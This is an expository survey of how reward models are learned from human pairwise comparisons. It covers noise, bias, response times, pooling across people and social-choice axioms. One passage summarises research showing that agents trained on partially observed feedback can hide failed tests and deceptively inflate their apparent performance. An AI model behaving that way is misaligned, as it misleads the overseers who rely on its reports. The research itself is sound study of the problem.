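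The exact ties in this example violate the better-than-chance condition, so the example doesn't contradict the consistency theorem. But near-ties cause almost the same problem. Suppose each group has ten items, and items in the first group beat items in the second 51% of the time. Of the 100 direct comparisons between the two groups, the first group wins a majority only about 54% of the time. Counting wins against all opponents separates the groups much better, with items in the first group averaging 19.6 wins and items in the second averaging 16.9.

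We can estimate how much data minimum disagreement wastes when the Bradley-Terry model is true. Suppose m items have nearly equal rewards, each pair is compared n times, and two of the items differ in reward by a small amount δ.

1. The person picks the better of the two with probability of about ½ + δ/4. The difference between the two items' shares of their direct comparisons therefore averages δ/2, with a variance of 1/n.
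2. Each of the other m − 2 items adds an average of δ/4 to the difference between their Borda sums, with a variance of 1/(2n). The total difference, including the direct comparisons, averages mδ/4 and has a variance of m/(2n).
3. Dividing the squared average by the variance gives nδ²/4 for the direct comparisons alone and mnδ²/8 for the Borda sums.

Ordering two of the m items by their Borda sums, and therefore by the Bradley-Terry fit, takes only 2/m times as many comparisons per pair as ordering them equally reliably by their direct comparisons alone. With ten items, that is one fifth as many.

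The difference is larger on Arena, a website that ranks AI models by asking users to choose between their outputs. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arena's top model beats the 20th only 58% of the time, and that each pair of models typically has tens to hundreds of comparisons. If the top 20 are evenly spaced in strength, each beats the next one down 50.4% of the time. With 100 comparisons per pair, direct comparisons would order two neighbours correctly only about 53% of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit to 100 such models would order two neighbours correctly about 70% of the time, provided the Bradley-Terry model is true.

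Shah and colleagues prove that if every choice probability is at least some fixed distance from one half, the minimum-disagreement ordering is accurate enough to estimate the choice probabilities at close to the best possible rate, even with one comparison per pair. A flat error rate satisfies the condition on choice probabilities.

For sparse data with many close calls, Shah and Wainwright recommend counting each item's wins. They show that this finds the k items with the highest Borda scores whenever the gap between the kth and next-highest scores is large enough, and that no method can succeed reliably if the gap is 56 times smaller. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the choice probabilities. But it applies to the Borda ordering, so in the three-reply example it means that counting will reliably put b first.

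An analyst with many answers per pair can detect this problem. Over 100 comparisons of a and b, the Bradley-Terry fit would predict about 39 wins for a, but the person would have picked a about 55 times, a difference too large to attribute to chance. This check is rarely possible for individual pairs in reward-model data, because most replies appear in only one comparison.

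## What happens when people's errors favour the worse option?

Suppose the person in the disc would endorse the direction 37° on reflection. But when they compare replies quickly, they give cautious wording too much weight and choose as if their direction were 67°. As before, they also err at random on 20% of pairs.

The two directions rank one sixth of all pairs differently. On those pairs, the person picks the option they would reject on reflection 80% of the time, so the better-than-chance condition fails. On the other pairs, they pick the better option 80% of the time. Overall, 70% of their choices match their considered values.

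The minimum-disagreement estimator nevertheless converges to 67°. All the assumptions of Theorem 2 hold if we treat 67° as the true direction, and none of them requires the person to endorse that direction. More data strengthens the support for this wrong answer. The chance that 37° fits the choices at least as well as 67° falls from 0.7% after 100 comparisons, as calculated earlier, to below one in a trillion after 1,000.

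The analyst cannot detect this bias from the choices. The best-fitting direction contradicts 20% of them, but an unbiased person who endorses 67° and errs on 20% of pairs would produce exactly the same distribution of data. So if the analyst allows for biases of this kind, the choices do not identify the person's considered values.

A bias that comes and goes can be less harmful. If it affects a share m of comparisons, the person picks the better option on the disputed pairs with probability 0.8 − 0.6m, which is above one half as long as m is below one half. Minimum disagreement therefore converges to 37° when m is 0.4 but to 67° when m is 0.6. A Bradley-Terry fit moves gradually as m increases, reaching about 49° at 0.4 and 55° at 0.6. It is never entirely right, but it does better than minimum disagreement once the bias affects more than half of comparisons.

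### Why a majority of choices may not reveal a preference

Economists often describe noisy choice with a random utility model. Each time a person compares x and y, the difference in utility they perceive, v, comes from a distribution with mean u(x) − u(y), and they pick x if v is positive. If they pick x 60% of the time, v is positive 60% of the time. But the mean of v could still be negative, so that y has the higher utility, if v is usually slightly positive and occasionally very negative.

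Without assumptions about the noise, choice probabilities reveal no preference between any two options. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) states this general result and says that specialists already knew it. The better-than-chance condition is one assumption about the noise, and it requires the median of v to have the same sign as the mean.

The paper's example is a choice between one dollar for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of 20 dollars. The person values m dollars at m^α, where α varies from moment to moment with their attitude to risk and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 1.4. The sure dollar is always worth 1 to them, and the gamble is worth 20^(α−1). They pick the sure dollar whenever α is below 1, which is 60% of the time. But the gamble has a higher average utility, about 1.05, because its utility rises to about 3.3 when they are most willing to take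 risks and falls only to about 0.17 when they are least willing.

The result of this example depends on how we scale utility across moods. If we instead fix the value of 20 dollars at 1 in every mood, the gamble is always worth 0.05 and the sure dollar is worth about 0.096 on average, so the sure dollar is better. Still, if we define the true preference by average utility, an analyst who assumes symmetric noise without evidence may get that preference backwards.

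### What response times add

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that response times can sometimes replace the assumption about noise. They assume that people answer faster when they perceive a larger utility difference, in either direction. Psychologists have found this pattern in many tasks, from judging which of two numbers is larger to choosing between colours. The analyst doesn't need to know how much faster people get.

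Let p be the probability that the person picks x. Let Fₓ(t) be the share of x choices that they make within time t, and F_y(t) the corresponding share of y choices. Then x is at least as good as y if

p · Fₓ(t) ≥ (1 − p) · F_y(t) for every t.

The left-hand side is the probability that the person picks x within time t, and the right-hand side is the same probability for y. So x must be ahead under every time limit. If the person picks x 55% of the time overall, but y is ahead among answers given within one second, the test is inconclusive.

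To see why this works, note that the answers given within time t are those for which the utility difference exceeded some size c. The condition therefore means that, for every c, differences of at least c in x's favour are at least as common as differences of at least c in y's favour. The mean difference is

u(x) − u(y) = ∫₀^∞ [ P(v ≥ c) − P(v ≤ −c) ] dc,

and the condition makes the integrand non-negative everywhere. If v were usually slightly positive but occasionally very negative, the person would make some very quick choices of y, and the condition would fail.

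In the gambling example, the fastest choices all favour the gamble, but most choices overall favour the sure dollar, so the test is inconclusive. If the noise is symmetric, as analysts usually assume and as it is in the Bradley-Terry model, the test recovers every preference correctly.

With symmetric noise, response times can order two options that the person never compared with each other. Suppose they pick z over x with probability p > 1/2, and let μ = u(z) − u(x). By symmetry, v is as likely to exceed 2μ as to fall below 0, and each has probability 1 − p. The fastest (1 − p)/p of the z choices are therefore those with v above 2μ. If p is 80%, for example, the analyst finds the time within which the person made the fastest quarter of their z choices. The shorter this time, the larger μ is. If the corresponding time for choices of z over y is shorter, u(z) exceeds u(y) by more than it exceeds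 u(x), so x ≻ y.

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, tested how much response times help in practice. Their main model is drift diffusion, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of the two options. The average rate of accumulation, called the drift, depends on the difference in utility between the options. Without the response times, this model reduces to the logistic choice probabilities of Bradley-Terry. The times help most with easy choices, because a person may nearly always pick the better option in two different pairs but still answer faster in the pair with the larger difference in utility.

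To estimate preferences, they code each choice as z = 1 or z = −1 and minimise the average of

(t/2) · g² − z · g,

where t is the response time and g is the model's prediction for the pair. The best g is the average of z divided by the average of t, and under drift diffusion this ratio is the drift divided by the threshold.

The data came from 100 people in an earlier experiment, each of whom made about 141 choices between an immediate payment and ten dollars after a delay. Echenique and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's first 100 choices and predicted the remaining 40 or so. The average error rate was 7.54% using choices alone and 6.27% when response times were added, which is about half a wrong prediction fewer per person. A different response-time model had an error rate of 12.15%, so the benefit depends on having a suitable model. Adding response times also raised the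 estimated discount factor for almost 90% of participants, making them appear more patient.

These results concern the prediction of choices, so a model that predicted someone's impatience would score well even if they were more impatient than they would like to be in all 141 choices. Response times do not help with the biased person in the disc either. In random utility models, the noise averages to zero, so a distortion that affects every comparison counts as part of the utility. If cautious wording always appeals to this person, they will probably choose it quickly too.

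### Judging by a single outcome

People can favour the worse option even if they make no mistake about what they see. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the aim is to rank three programs for controlling a robot by their average score.

| Program | Score in one trial | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 with probability 30%, otherwise 0 | 0.30 |
| B | 1 with probability 70%, otherwise 0 | 0.70 |
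| C | 0.8 or 0.9, equally likely | 0.85 |

A judge compares two programs by watching one trial of each and picking the one that scored higher. B beats C whenever B succeeds, which is 70% of the time, although C is better on average. C beats A 70% of the time, and B also beats A 70% of the time if the judge breaks ties at random. Someone who preferred B ≻ C ≻ A and made errors at a flat rate of 30% would choose with exactly the same probabilities. Bradley-Terry and minimum disagreement therefore both converge to B ≻ C ≻ A.

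Standard statistical safeguards don't help, because they only protect against sampling error. Badithela and colleagues applied a correction meant to keep the risk of a wrong ranking to 5%. With 1,000 comparisons and one variant of the Bradley-Terry model, the procedure still gave a conclusive but wrong ranking in five of six runs and was inconclusive in the other.

When trial scores are available, as they often are in robotics, the analyst can average them. Showing the judge more trials would also help. If the judge compared average scores over two trials of each program, B would have to succeed twice to beat C, which happens 49% of the time. Because this is just under half, the better-than-chance condition would hold again, and both estimators would put C first. A person who compares two chatbots by a single reply from each could make the same kind of error if one chatbot is usually excellent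 but sometimes terrible.

A related problem arises when developers use comparisons to teach a model how likely different events are. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that predicts what happens when a robot arm pushes a cube. A truthful judge sees two descriptions of possible outcomes and picks the one closer to what actually happened.

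A simpler case shows what can go wrong. Suppose a ball ends up on the left or on the right, each half the time, and never in the middle, and the option closer to the ball wins each comparison. "Middle" beats "left" whenever the ball goes right, and beats "right" whenever it goes left, so it wins half of its comparisons with each. "Left" and "right" also beat each other half the time. A Bradley-Terry fit therefore gives each option a probability of one third, even though the ball never ends up in the middle.

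The robot experiment started with an accurate model, but Bradley-Terry training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the simulated cases. More comparisons didn't fix this. When Shi and colleagues fitted the same comparisons with a likelihood that included the judge's rule, at most 1.4 points ended up on such outcomes. The comparisons therefore contained enough information, but the analyst needed to know how the judge had produced them. Shi and colleagues knew the rule exactly, which is rarely possible with human judges.

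### Mistaken beliefs

People also choose the worse option when they are wrong about its consequences. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider people who compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, as in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues. In their example, an agent on a grid should reach a treasure quickly, and each step carries a penalty of 1. Clip A has a total penalty of 1 and takes the agent to the left edge. Clip B has a total penalty of 2 but moves the agent towards the treasure. Two people who want the same thing can prefer different clips. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end prefers B, but someone who wrongly believes that an agent leaving on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure, prefers A.

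An analyst who assumes that the choice depends only on the rewards within each clip can't explain why anyone would pick B. An analyst who assumes that the person understands the grid will interpret a choice of A as evidence that they value being at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy instead score each clip by

(rewards within the clip) + V(final position),

where V is the person's own estimate of the rewards still to come, whether or not it is correct. The analyst estimates the rewards and V together, then discards V.

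This separation is possible because V depends only on where a clip ends. If two clips end in the same place, V cancels out, and the person's choice reveals how they value what happened along the way. Comparisons between clips with different endings then reveal V. In chess, a person may nearly always prefer clips in which their side captures the queen, and the fitted model can represent this as a belief that capturing it helps them win.

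The Alignment Theorem gives conditions under which this works. The person's goals must be expressible as a sum of rewards, and their choices between clips must reflect a single fixed picture of how the agent and its environment will behave afterwards. In that picture, the starting position must not matter in the long run. If these conditions hold, any rewards and V that reproduce all the person's preferences between clips will express their goals correctly. The person's beliefs can be badly wrong, but they must be stable, so the theorem does not cover someone who changes their mind about the grid halfway through.

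The person must also see what happened in each clip. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Suppose one AI agent reports that a test failed, and another hides the failure. A person who sees only the final messages may prefer the second agent, though they would prefer the first if they saw everything. Their choices then reward the agent for looking successful.

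Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training on feedback from someone who sees only part of what happens is guaranteed to produce an agent that deceptively inflates its performance, goes out of its way to justify its behaviour to make an impression, or both. They also show that if the analyst knows what the person could see and takes it into account, the feedback in some cases determines how good each course of events is, up to an added constant. In other realistic cases, some ambiguity remains however much feedback there is, because the person's choices can't depend on differences they never notice.

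### People who are still learning what they want

A person may also choose badly at first because they don't yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries films of many genres before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. An observer sees which films they pick, but not how much they enjoy them.

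What the observer can learn depends on how the person behaves after learning what they like. Suppose we know only that the person's choices become nearly as good, on average, as always picking the best option. The observer can then do almost as well by copying the person's latest choice. But no method can guarantee that the observer's estimates of the rewards will become accurate. Someone who has found their favourite genre may stop watching the others, so the observer gets no further evidence about how much worse those are.

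Alternatively, a person may continue to choose inferior options occasionally, with probabilities that depend on their current estimates of the rewards. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model with reward estimates that gradually approach the true rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can then recover the rewards from how often the person picks each option, provided the observer knows how strongly rewards affect the person's choices. The persistent mistakes help the observer because their frequency shows how far apart the rewards are.

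For the estimators in this literature, early errors matter less as later choices accumulate. Suppose the person in the disc follows the biased direction, 67°, for their first 200 comparisons and their considered direction, 37°, after that. Once there are more than 400 comparisons, the considered direction is expected to agree with more of the whole record than the biased one. If the analyst stopped at 300, the estimate would probably still be close to 67°.

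### Can behaviour separate values from irrationality?

All these remedies assume something about how people's choices go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an analyst cannot avoid such assumptions by inferring both a person's values and their irrationality from behaviour alone.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and limitations. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For the person in the disc, at least three explanations fit equally well.

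| Considered direction | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| 67° | They pick the better option 80% of the time |
| 37° | They overvalue caution, as described above |
| 247° | They pick the worse option 80% of the time |

In general, every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. An AI system that tried to act on the person's values could therefore do very badly. However it acts, its shortfall under some compatible reward function is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

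When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function.

Some of the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves the way they do. Another is that their only goal is to do exactly what they do. These explanations require little more than a description of the behaviour, whereas a reasonable account of someone's values and biases has to specify which of their habits are mistakes.

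**The opposite values are about as simple as the true ones.** If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back before choosing, the behaviour stays the same. This adds only a couple of minus signs to the program. The direction 247° in the table comes from this double reversal.

The claim about absurd explanations is the weaker of the two. It relies on a reasonable account being more complex than the behaviour it explains, and the argument for that is informal. The shortest program that produces a person's behaviour might work through values and biases. The absurd explanations would then have to contain that program, so they would be slightly longer than the reasonable one. A similar argument would also let "these events simply happen" replace the laws of nature in physics. The minus-sign argument doesn't have this weakness, because even if the true explanation were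 the shortest, its opposite would be almost as short, and such a small difference in length is a poor reason to trust one over the other.

This doesn't conflict with the recovery theorems, because they don't depend on inferring the errors from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst needs "normative assumptions", which observation can't supply. They add that people must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. The better-than-chance condition is a modest assumption of this kind. It doesn't specify the person's biases or how often they err, yet it leaves 67° as the only candidate in the table. That answer is wrong if the person endorses 37°.

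The analyst can still learn something from an even weaker assumption, that the person's choices match their considered values on at least 70% of randomly drawn pairs. The choices agree with the direction 67° on 80% of pairs, and agreement falls by one percentage point for every 3° away from it. So the considered direction must be within 30° of 67°, a range that includes 37°. If the analyst assumes agreement on at least half of all pairs, the range widens to 90° on either side, which still excludes the opposite direction. More choices of the same kind won't narrow either range, so the analyst would need a stronger assumption or a different kind of evidence.

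### Finding the flipped labels

AI developers would like to find the individual comparisons that people got wrong, so that they can remove or reverse them. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a limit on this. Suppose we know the true rewards exactly, choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and each recorded label has a 50% chance of having been reversed. If the two rewards differ by d, even the best possible method misjudges whether a label was reversed with probability

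1 / (1 + e^|d|).

The best method for judging whether an answer was reversed is wrong 27% of the time if the reward gap between the options is 1, and 12% of the time if it is 2. People sometimes pick the lower-reward option anyway, so a surprising answer may not have been reversed. With 10,000 comparisons that all have a gap of 2, the method would misjudge about 1,200 of them.

Finding every reversed label among n comparisons requires gaps of order log n. For 10,000 comparisons, log n is about 9.2, and a gap of that size means the person picks the better option 99.99% of the time. If a fixed share of the gaps stays below some limit as n grows, the chance of finding every reversed label falls to zero. These results assume one answer per comparison, as is usual in reward-model data. Repeated independent answers would make it easier to tell ordinary wavering from a reversed label, provided the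 reversal affects only one of the answers.

A model can still learn the ordering without finding every error. Luo and colleagues give each comparison a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the label is reliable, ½ that it is uninformative and 0 that it is reversed. They alternate between fitting the model and updating the weights, which reduces the influence of labels that the model strongly contradicts and can eventually reverse them. They prove that in a model with linear rewards, like the disc, the estimated direction converges to the true one even if a fixed share of labels are reversed. The proof requires the reward gaps to grow with the sample and the initial fit to point in roughly the right direction.

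They also fine-tuned a language model with 10–30% of the labels reversed. Its performance didn't fall as the share of reversed labels grew, and it beat a model trained on clean labels with the standard method.

The method needs a good starting point for the same reason that behaviour alone can't rule out opposite values. If we reverse every label and replace every weight w with 1 − w, the model fits the data exactly as well. Luo and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by starting from an ordinary fit, which treats most labels as correct. That is reasonable if the errors are scattered, but it could backfire for the biased person in the disc. The initial fit would be close to 67°, so the method would tend to treat choices that contradict 67° as suspect. On the disputed pairs, these are the choices in which the person followed their considered values, so the method could reverse some of the most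 valuable labels in the data set.

A small set of labels known to be correct can help. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, study ratings of single replies as good or bad, where the error rate may differ from one reply to the next. Let μ be the probability that someone rates a good reply as bad, and ν the probability that they rate a bad reply as good. Then

P(rated good) = (1 − μ − ν) · P(truly good) + ν.

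The ratings give only the left-hand side, so they generally can't determine the three unknowns on the right. For example, if 60% of raters call a reply good, it may be good 60% of the time, with raters making no errors, or it may always be good, with each rater having a 40% chance of misjudging it.

Pan and colleagues train a network to predict μ and ν for each reply, choosing predictions that make the corrected noisy ratings match the clean ones as closely as possible on similar replies. They then train the reward model with a loss that corrects for the estimated error rates. If the estimates are right and μ + ν is below 1 for every reply, this loss equals the loss on clean ratings on average. The condition on μ + ν means that the correction still requires good replies to be more likely than bad ones to get a good rating. In experiments, their reward models were more accurate than those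 from competing methods for noisy labels. They did not test the method on pairwise comparisons.

In the disc, a few clean comparisons would expose the bias. If 37° and 67° rank a pair differently, a single correct answer rules out one of them, and 20 random pairs have a 97% chance of including at least one such pair. An analyst who deliberately chooses such a pair needs only one comparison. A reward model with thousands of features could be biased in many more ways, so a small clean set may miss some of them.

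The clean labels must also be free of the bias that affects the rest. Pan and colleagues suggest getting them from expert audits or repeated annotation. Repetition removes random errors, but it would only reinforce the bias of the person in the disc. To get a clean answer from them, the analyst would have to change the conditions of the choice, for instance by giving them more time or pointing out the effect of cautious wording.

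## What is learned when many people's choices are pooled?

We can apply the recovery theorems to a pool of people by treating it as one noisy person whose probability of choosing x over y is the share of people who prefer x. But this imaginary person must have a preference in the class and satisfy the better-than-chance condition. Even if nobody in the pool ever errs, there may be no such preference.

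Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, give the standard example, known as the Condorcet paradox. Each of these rankings belongs to a third of the population:

- x ≻ y ≻ z
- y ≻ z ≻ x
- z ≻ x ≻ y

If three equal groups rank the options x > y > z, y > z > x and z > x > y, then two thirds of people prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. The majority preferences form a cycle even though every individual's ranking is transitive. The three groups' rankings tie for the fewest disagreements, each contradicting 44% of choices. The minimum-disagreement estimator therefore returns whichever of the three best fits the sample, and more data never resolves the tie. A Bradley-Terry fit gives x, y and z equal rewards because each wins half of its comparisons.

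A well-behaved preference class doesn't prevent this. If the disc contains three equal groups with directions 0°, 120° and 240°, those three directions tie for the fewest disagreements, and the Bradley-Terry fit gives every option the same reward. A class that allowed intransitive preferences could represent the cycle, but it would not determine which of x, y and z is best.

Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, even with three labelers, the probability of a cycle somewhere among the replies approaches 1 as the number of replies grows. Such results depend on how people's rankings vary, because people who all share one ranking never produce a cycle.

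A cycle may also disappear when a reward model's features don't distinguish all the replies in it. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) give x, y and z the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A model that uses only the first feature must give x and z the same reward, so it has no cycle to fit. A model that uses both features can distinguish all three replies. But to predict a two-thirds majority at every step, it would need to put x's reward 0.69 above y's, y's 0.69 above z's, and z's 0.69 above x's, which is impossible.

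Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features reduce one source of loss and increase another, and in their experiments an intermediate number of features often worked best. But a model can always ignore extra features, so adding them can't increase the total loss with unlimited data and the best possible fit. Any harm must therefore come from how the reward is fitted.

### Majority support or breadth of support

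Pooling can cause trouble even when the majorities are transitive. Suppose 60% of people rank a ≻ b ≻ c and 40% rank b ≻ c ≻ a. The majority prefers a to b and a to c, and everyone prefers b to c. With equal numbers of comparisons, the Borda sums are

- a: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2
- b: 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4
- c: 0.4 + 0.0 = 0.4

so b comes first. The Bradley-Terry fit has the same ordering, as shown earlier, with rewards of about 1.24 for a, 1.55 for b and 0 for c.

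| Choice | Share of people | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 42% |
| a over c | 60% | 78% |
| b over c | 100% | 82% |

Minimum disagreement returns a ≻ b ≻ c, which contradicts 27% of choices, compared with 33% for b ≻ a ≻ c. This resembles the earlier example of three chatbot replies, where putting b first was a mistake because one person truly preferred a. Here nobody has made a mistake, so it is less clear which ranking is right.

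The case for a is that most people rank it first, so it would win a vote against either rival. The case for b is that nobody ranks it last, while 40% rank a last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable options, so it tends to select a compromise that no group strongly objects to. They also give the classic criticism that the rule can favour bland replies over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

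Without c, a would beat b by 60 to 40, so much depends on what c is. If c is a very different reply, then 40% of people preferring even c to a suggests that they object strongly to a. But if c is a slightly worse copy of b, we learn almost nothing from its position about how strongly they object. Halpern and colleagues point out that replies sampled from a language model often include many variants of the same answer. The winner could then depend on how many variants of b the model happened to produce, which has nothing to do with what people value.

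Someone who cares about average benefit can't tell from these rankings whether a or b is better. Suppose the 60% value a, b and c at 10, 9 and 0, and the 40% value them at 0, 10 and 5. The averages are 6 for a and 9.4 for b. If the values are instead 10, 1 and 0 for the 60% and 8, 10 and 9 for the 40%, the averages are 9.2 for a and 4.6 for b. Both cases have the same rankings, so error-free comparisons would be the same too.

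### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat differences between people as one case of hidden context, which is anything that affects the answers but isn't an input to the reward model. They write the utility of option a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. The probability of choosing a over b is the probability, over random draws of z, that u(a, z) is larger than u(b, z). The variable z enters this formula in the same way whether it represents who is answering, which instructions they received, or a passing mood that makes them misjudge a reply.

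Their main example is a chatbot that advises students about college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users are high-income, and that mentioning the grant lowers the benefit to each of them by one unit but raises it by ten for each of the others. Mentioning it raises the average benefit by 1.2 units per student, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to penalise it.

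Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ordering matches average utility if hidden context adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every option. This assumption reasonably describes random wavering, but it doesn't fit the Pell Grant example, where income matters far more for one reply than for the other. They also prove that, in general, no method can always recover the ordering by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The two sets of values for a, b and c above illustrate why.

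Pooling also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the 60–40 example, the larger group can get its favourite by claiming to rank a ≻ c ≻ b. The reported share who prefer b to c then falls from 100% to 40%, and the Borda sums become 1.2 for a, 0.8 for b and 1.0 for c.

To test the effect of hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a public data set in which people judged about half the comparisons by helpfulness and the rest by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness data, one on the harmlessness data and one on both, then checked how often each scored a harmful reply above a safe one on prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. The helpfulness model did so 52% of the time, the harmlessness model 4%, and the model trained on both 25%.

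Their remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single score. If the distribution is wide, the training data probably contain conflicting judgements about similar replies. Developers can then rate a reply by the low end of its distribution. In one version of the method, this reduced the rate of harmful preferences from 32% to 13% without lowering accuracy on helpfulness. A wide distribution indicates that something is missing from the model's inputs, but not whether people had different values, followed different instructions or made mistakes.

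#### Asking the same person again

If each person answers only once, we can estimate the average choice probability from the data, but that isn't enough to determine the average reward gap. Suppose 60% of people prefer x by a reward gap of 2, 40% prefer y by a gap of 4, and everyone chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. They pick x about 54% of the time overall, but the average reward of y is higher by 0.4. More information about each person would help to recover the average gap.

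Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, show that repeated questions can solve this problem. If a person picks x with probability p, their reward gap is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which equals the infinite sum

(p − (1−p)) + (p² − (1−p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1−p)³)/3 + …

An analyst can estimate p² without bias by checking whether two answers both favour x, p³ by checking three answers, and so on. With d answers from each person, the analyst can estimate the first d terms and average them over everyone. The omitted terms shrink exponentially as d grows, so the number of answers needed per person grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that matters. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this logarithmic growth.

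Few data sets contain so many repeats. Aiyer and Shao report that Arena's January 2024 data had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The method also assumes that the same reward gap makes everyone equally consistent. If some people answer more consistently because they are more careful, the method will overestimate how much they care compared with others.

### When training reverses a unanimous preference

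Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Its practitioners often judge a method by axioms, which are properties that any reasonable method should have. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers x to y, x must rank above y.
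- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can represent it, the method must return it.

The 60–40 example shows that Bradley-Terry violates the majority axiom, but it does respect unanimity as long as each reply has its own reward and every pair has the same number of comparisons. If everyone prefers x to y, then anyone who prefers y to a third reply also prefers x to that reply, so x has a higher Borda score than y.

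Ge and colleagues prove, however, that when rewards must be a weighted sum of features, fitting them with any loss in a broad family of convex losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss, can violate both axioms.

A version of their example fits in the disc. Suppose 60% of people have a direction of 76°, so they care mostly about caution. The other 40% have a direction of 180°, so they want less thorough replies and don't care how cautious the replies are. Both groups compare four replies: a = (0.8, 0.4), b = (0.4, 0.4), c = (0, 0), and c′, which is c moved a tiny distance in the direction (−2, 1). The 60% rank them a ≻ b ≻ c′ ≻ c, and the 40% rank them c′ ≻ c ≻ b ≻ a. Everyone prefers c′ to c, and every other pair splits 60 to 40.

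With equal numbers of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry fit has a direction of about 26°, which ranks c above c′. Replies a and b are equally cautious, so the fit can account for a beating b only by rewarding thoroughness. Since c′ is a little less thorough than c, it gets a lower reward. The unanimous votes for c′ barely affect the fit, because c and c′ are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

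Using only the majority's answer for each pair doesn't solve the problem. Ge and colleagues construct a case in which the majority prefers one reply to each of the others, but no linear reward can rank it first. Any method that learns a linear reward must therefore rank some rival above it. Whichever rival that is, the same majorities could come from a population that unanimously considers that rival worse.

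Minimum disagreement satisfies the majority axiom but can also violate unanimity. In Ge and colleagues' example, six people each give weights w₁ to w₇ to seven features. How a person ranks replies 1 and 2 depends on whether w₁ > w₂, and all six agree that it is. The other 18 replies form six groups of three, and the ranking within each group depends on one of the inequalities w₂ > w₃, w₃ > w₄, and so on up to w₇ > w₁. Five of the six people agree with each of these, but the seven inequalities can't all hold at once. Reversing a five-to-one inequality swaps three pairs and adds 12 disagreements, while reversing the unanimous one swaps one pair and adds six. Minimum disagreement therefore reverses the unanimous one.

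This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, which requires the true preference to be in the class. A class can contain each person's preference without containing the majority's. Here, each of the six people has a linear preference and their majorities form a transitive ranking, but no linear reward represents that ranking.

Ge and colleagues propose a method based on the Copeland ranking that ranks replies from the top down. At each position, it considers only the replies that a linear reward could place there without changing the earlier positions or reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most other replies by majority vote. This satisfies both axioms and runs in polynomial time. However, the analyst needs to know which reply the majority prefers in each pair and which preferences are unanimous, and most reward-model data sets have too few answers per pair to establish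 either.

### Can larger models or better data satisfy the axioms?

Real reward models are much more flexible than a weighted sum of two features. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that this flexibility alone doesn't guarantee unanimity. Unanimity can still be violated by polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and by neural networks with suitably bounded weights and one hidden layer, whatever its fixed width of at least two.

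The proof for polynomials uses enough replies to leave the model no freedom, then adds a near copy of one of them, like c′ above. A polynomial of degree 10 requires 112 replies. The replies are chosen to produce a violation in a model of a particular size, so the proof shows that violations can happen but not that they are common.

Hollender and Kraiczy also show that data can restore unanimity for linear rewards if the differences between compared replies have the same length and point equally often in every direction. The disc with uniform sampling shows why balanced directions help. As noted earlier, the Bradley-Terry direction there is the average direction from the rejected option to the chosen one. For a person who never errs, this average points along their own w, so for a pool of such people it points along the sum of everyone's w. If everyone prefers x to y, then w·(x − y) is positive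 for each person's w and therefore also for the sum.

Even with balanced data, the fit can contradict the majority. If 60% of people have a direction of 37° and 40% have one of 67°, the majority agrees with 37° on every pair, but the Bradley-Terry fit is about 49°. Minimum disagreement returns 37° and gives the minority no influence, so violating the majority axiom might be the better choice.

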